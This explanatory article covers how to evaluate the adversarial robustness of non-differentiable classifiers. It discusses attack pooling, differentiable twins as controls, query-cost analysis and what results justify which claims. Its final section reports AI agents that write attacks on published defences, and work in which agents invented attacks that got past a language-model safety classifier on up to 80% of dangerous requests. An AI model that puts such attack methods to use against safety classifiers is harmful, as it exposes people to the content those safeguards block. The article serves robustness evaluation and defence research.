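To save time, the evaluator can run the slowest attack only on the images the other attacks failed to break. PGD and transfer together leave 380 of the 900 images for the decision-based attack. The evaluator should still run it on a random sample of the other 520, because otherwise nobody can tell how strong it is by itself.

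Pooling attacks is valid only if every success respects the same threat model. The L2 form of HopSkipJump may return an image that breaks the L∞ budget, so the evaluator has to measure the change before counting the image as a success. A model with random components gets some images wrong by chance, and pooling more attacks counts more of these errors as successes. To avoid this, the evaluator can run each saved image many times and count it only if the model usually gets it wrong.

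### A differentiable twin as a control

When an image survives the attacks, the model may be robust on it, or the attacks may not work there. To tell which, the evaluator needs a comparison model whose robustness can be measured reliably. The natural choice is a differentiable twin, which is trained on the same data to similar accuracy but uses smooth operations in place of flat ones. For a sign network, the twin has the same layers with an ordinary activation, and for a forest it can be a small neural network. Unlike a substitute, the twin learns from the true labels and is attacked to measure its own robustness.

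The accuracies have to be close because a model can gain robustness by giving up accuracy. For example, a classifier that gives every input the same label is useless, but no attack can make it misclassify an input it gets right.

Suppose the twin in the invented example classifies 91% of the images correctly, and PGD with an ordinary gradient leaves 3%.

| Attack | Sign network | Twin |
|---|---|---|
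| None | 90% | 91% |
| PGD | 58% | 3% |
| Transfer and decision-based, combined | 25% | 12% |
| All three, combined | 21% | 3% |

On the twin, the other two attacks alone give a robust accuracy of 12%, but adding PGD shows that it is at most 3%. The two attacks therefore overestimate the twin's robust accuracy by at least nine points, and much of the sign network's 25% could be the same kind of error. The sign network still scores 13 points higher than the twin under these two attacks, which is a reason to investigate further. This doesn't establish that the network is more robust, because flat scores or a more irregular boundary may make the attacks less effective on it.

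Misses in real tests can be much larger. On the adversarially trained ResNet50 of Djilani and colleagues, transfer attacks missed almost everything that AutoAttack found. An evaluator who had seen this on a twin would not treat a failed transfer attack on the flat model as evidence of robustness.

Removing the flat part can also support a claim of robustness. ME-Net, one of the thirteen defences, discards random pixels and reconstructs the image before classifying it. BPDA with averaging over the random choices reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 15%. Tramèr and colleagues then removed the reconstruction, and the attack got no stronger. They concluded that the reconstruction was not hindering the attack and that the trained network really was somewhat robust.

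### From the pattern of results to the claim

| Pattern of results | Verdict | Permitted claim |
|---|---|---|
| The attacks, including PGD, break most inputs within the budget | Vulnerable | "Robust accuracy is at most X%" |
| PGD breaks few inputs, but other attacks break many of those it missed | Masked and vulnerable | "Robust accuracy is at most X%; the higher figure under PGD came from masking" |
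| Different kinds of attack have converged and leave a sizable share unbroken, and the same attacks work well on the twin | Not broken within a stated effort | "We found no adversarial example for X% of the inputs with the following attacks and settings" |
| A solver or a proof covers the inputs | Certified | "At least Z% of these test inputs are robust at this budget, in this norm" |
| The attacks have not converged, or they also fail on the twin | None yet | "These tests were too weak to decide" |

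A claim of vulnerability needs only the saved adversarial inputs, and neither a twin nor a convergence plot can weaken it. A verdict of "not broken" needs all of the controls and still describes only the attacks tried, since only a certificate justifies calling the model "robust" without qualification.

The verdict can also differ between inputs. In the invented example, the network is masked and vulnerable on most images, and the verdict for the remaining 21% is at best "not broken". If the network is small enough, the evaluator can pass those 210 images to a solver. Suppose the solver certifies 60, finds adversarial examples for 90 and times out on the other 60. Robust accuracy then lies between 6% and 12%, and the claim should give both numbers.

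To prove that model A is more robust than model B, an evaluator must show that the share of inputs on which A is certified robust exceeds the share on which B survived attack. If A only survives more attacks than B, the attacks may be less suited to A. This is a constant danger for flat models, because they are usually compared with smooth networks, which attackers have had years to practise on. For comparisons with an earlier defence, Carlini and colleagues add that the evaluator should use that defence's accuracy under the strongest published attack, even if the original paper reported a much higher figure.

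A claim should come with enough detail for someone else to try to overturn it:

- the norm, the budget, and which inputs the evaluator attacked
- accuracy without an attack, for the model and for its twin
- the attacks, with their step sizes, sampling radii and surrogates, and how the evaluator chose them
- the maximum number of queries per input, and the median for the successes
- the number of restarts, for which Carlini and colleagues suggest at least ten
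- the result after half the queries and after all of them
- the code, the model and the altered inputs
- the date

For the invented network, the claim might read: "At an L∞ budget of 8/255, robust accuracy on 1,000 test images is at most 21.0%. With PGD alone, the figure was 58.0% because of gradient masking. The other attacks used up to 100,000 queries per image and ten restarts, and the second half of the queries lowered the combined figure by 0.4 points. On a differentiable twin, the attacks other than PGD overestimated robust accuracy by at least nine points, so the true figure may be well below 21%."

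### Obstruction as a cost

Builders of flat models can still argue that, even if adversarial examples exist, the missing gradient makes them harder to find, and that security often consists of making attacks take more effort rather than preventing them forever.

The argument is legitimate if the attacker can only send queries, something limits those queries, and the claim is about how many queries an attack needs, not about robust accuracy. A fraud detector behind a paid interface might qualify. Carlini and colleagues require an attack to stay within the threat model the defender states, so an attack that uses the weights would not refute a claim about the number of queries needed.

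A flat model can raise that price only when the attacker sees scores and those scores are coarse. If the interface returns only labels, flatness adds nothing. The threshold and sigmoid versions of the grey-picture classifier agree on every picture's label, so a label-only attack needs exactly as many queries against either. The owner of a smooth model can achieve much the same increase in price by hiding its scores. At an invented price of $1 per thousand queries, the median attack of Ilyas and colleagues on Inception-v3 would cost $11.55 per image with all the scores and $2,700 with only the label.

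Total queries are not always the right unit. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, point out that a system for catching malware or harmful content treats queries unequally. A query that it flags as bad may lead to throttling or a suspended account, so it costs the attacker more than one that passes. With n queries at price c, of which m are flagged at an extra cost b each, the attack costs

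C = c·n + b·m

Suppose each query costs a tenth of a cent, the service closes an account after 50 flagged queries, and a new account costs $2. Each flagged query then costs an extra 4 cents. An attack that sends 20,000 queries and gets 5,000 flagged costs $20 + $200 = $220. An attack that sends 40,000 queries but gets only 1,000 flagged costs $40 + $40 = $80. The second attack costs almost two thirds less, but an owner who counted only queries would think it costs twice as much.

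Debenedetti and colleagues developed such attacks, which reduced the number of flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. The total number of queries rose moderately in some cases and much more in others. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) presents a framework for adapting decision-based attacks to any ratio between the two costs. A cost claim should be based on an attack tuned to the actual costs, and should include the same measurement for the twin.

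The median number of queries can also mislead, because attackers choose their targets. Someone who needs one piece of malware to get through will try many variants and keep the one that succeeds with the fewest queries, so the owner should also report the number of queries needed for the easiest 1% of inputs. Some queries are also needed only once. After 1,000 probes, the attacker knows the sign of nearly every weight in the grey-picture classifier and can use those signs on any other picture without another query.

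Cost claims go out of date quickly, too. According to *Rewriting the Budget*, later decision-based attacks needed between ten and a thousand times fewer queries than the early ones. A saving of that size would cut the $2,700 to between $2.70 and $270.

The argument fails altogether against an attacker who has the weights. Queries to the attacker's own copy take only computing time and can't get an account suspended, and the attacker can also replace a derivative, read the sums behind a vote or run a solver. Weights are also poorly suited to being kept secret like an encryption key. Carlini and colleagues say that a defender must be able to replace a legitimate secret easily, and that an attacker must not be able to extract it through queries. Replacing the weights means training a new model, which may well share the old one's adversarial examples, and queries reveal enough about many models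 to build a working substitute.

### Agents that write attacks

Whether a defence counted as "not broken" used to depend heavily on whether any expert had tried to break it. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues counted about one paper re-testing defences for every ten proposing them. AI agents that can read a paper, run its code and write an attack reduce this dependence on experts.

Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, built a benchmark for this skill. It has 51 implementations of defences from real research code, and 24 that experts had rewritten as clean exercises. The agent gets the code, a budget and 1,000 images, and has to return altered images. It succeeds if the defence's accuracy falls below half of its accuracy on unaltered images. In the version of March 2025, the agent worked through four steps, and the best model on real code, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got this far:

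| Step | Defences out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Run the defended model correctly | 31 |
| Make it differentiable | 22 |
| Find a useful direction with FGSM | 13 |
| Break it with PGD | 11 |

Flat operations were a major obstacle. When the agent could run a model but not differentiate it, the cause was almost always a component with no obvious smooth version. In one case, an agent wrapped the whole non-differentiable part in a custom gradient that returned the sum of the pixels, which was nonzero but useless. When PGD failed because of obfuscated gradients, the agent never found the right fix.

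The results improved within months. In the final version of *AutoAdvExBench*, from July 2025, Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences and 79% of the clean exercises. Several agents together broke 37% and 87%. A literature search in December 2026 found no results for newer models. Agents have become much better at long programming tasks since July 2025, so they can probably now break well over 37% of the real defences.

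Recent work on other targets supports this. *Claudini*, from 2026, describes agents that start from a library of more than 30 attacks on language models and invent better ones. Against one safety model, their best attack succeeded on up to 80% of dangerous requests, compared with less than 50% for existing methods. Routine testing has also become cheap. Eniolade (2026), in *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, gave agents a written audit for medical prediction models, some of them random forests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 each completed all 18 of their audits, for totals of $12 and $8 respectively. But the audit was too light to justify the verdict "not broken", even if run perfectly. It used one-step FGSM through a substitute and a boundary walk of at most 100 steps.

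Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that no automated tool could ever evaluate robustness comprehensively. They were thinking of fixed programs such as AutoAttack. An agent can follow the method those researchers used by reading the code, guessing at the weak point and revising the guess. Their no-free-lunch rule still holds for any attack the agent ends up with, so a model can resist that attack without being robust.

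Agents therefore make the absence of a reported break weaker evidence of robustness. In the March 2025 tests, an attempt cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, so an evaluator who claims "not broken" in 2026 without having an agent attack the model has left out one of the cheapest tests available. If the agent succeeds, a short script can confirm the break by measuring the changes to the inputs and running the original model on them. If it fails, the evaluator should report which agent was used, how many attempts it made and what they cost, and should treat the failure as only weak evidence of robustness. Human researchers had already broken some of the benchmark's defences in published papers, and giving the early 2025 agents the attack paper did not significantly improve their results.
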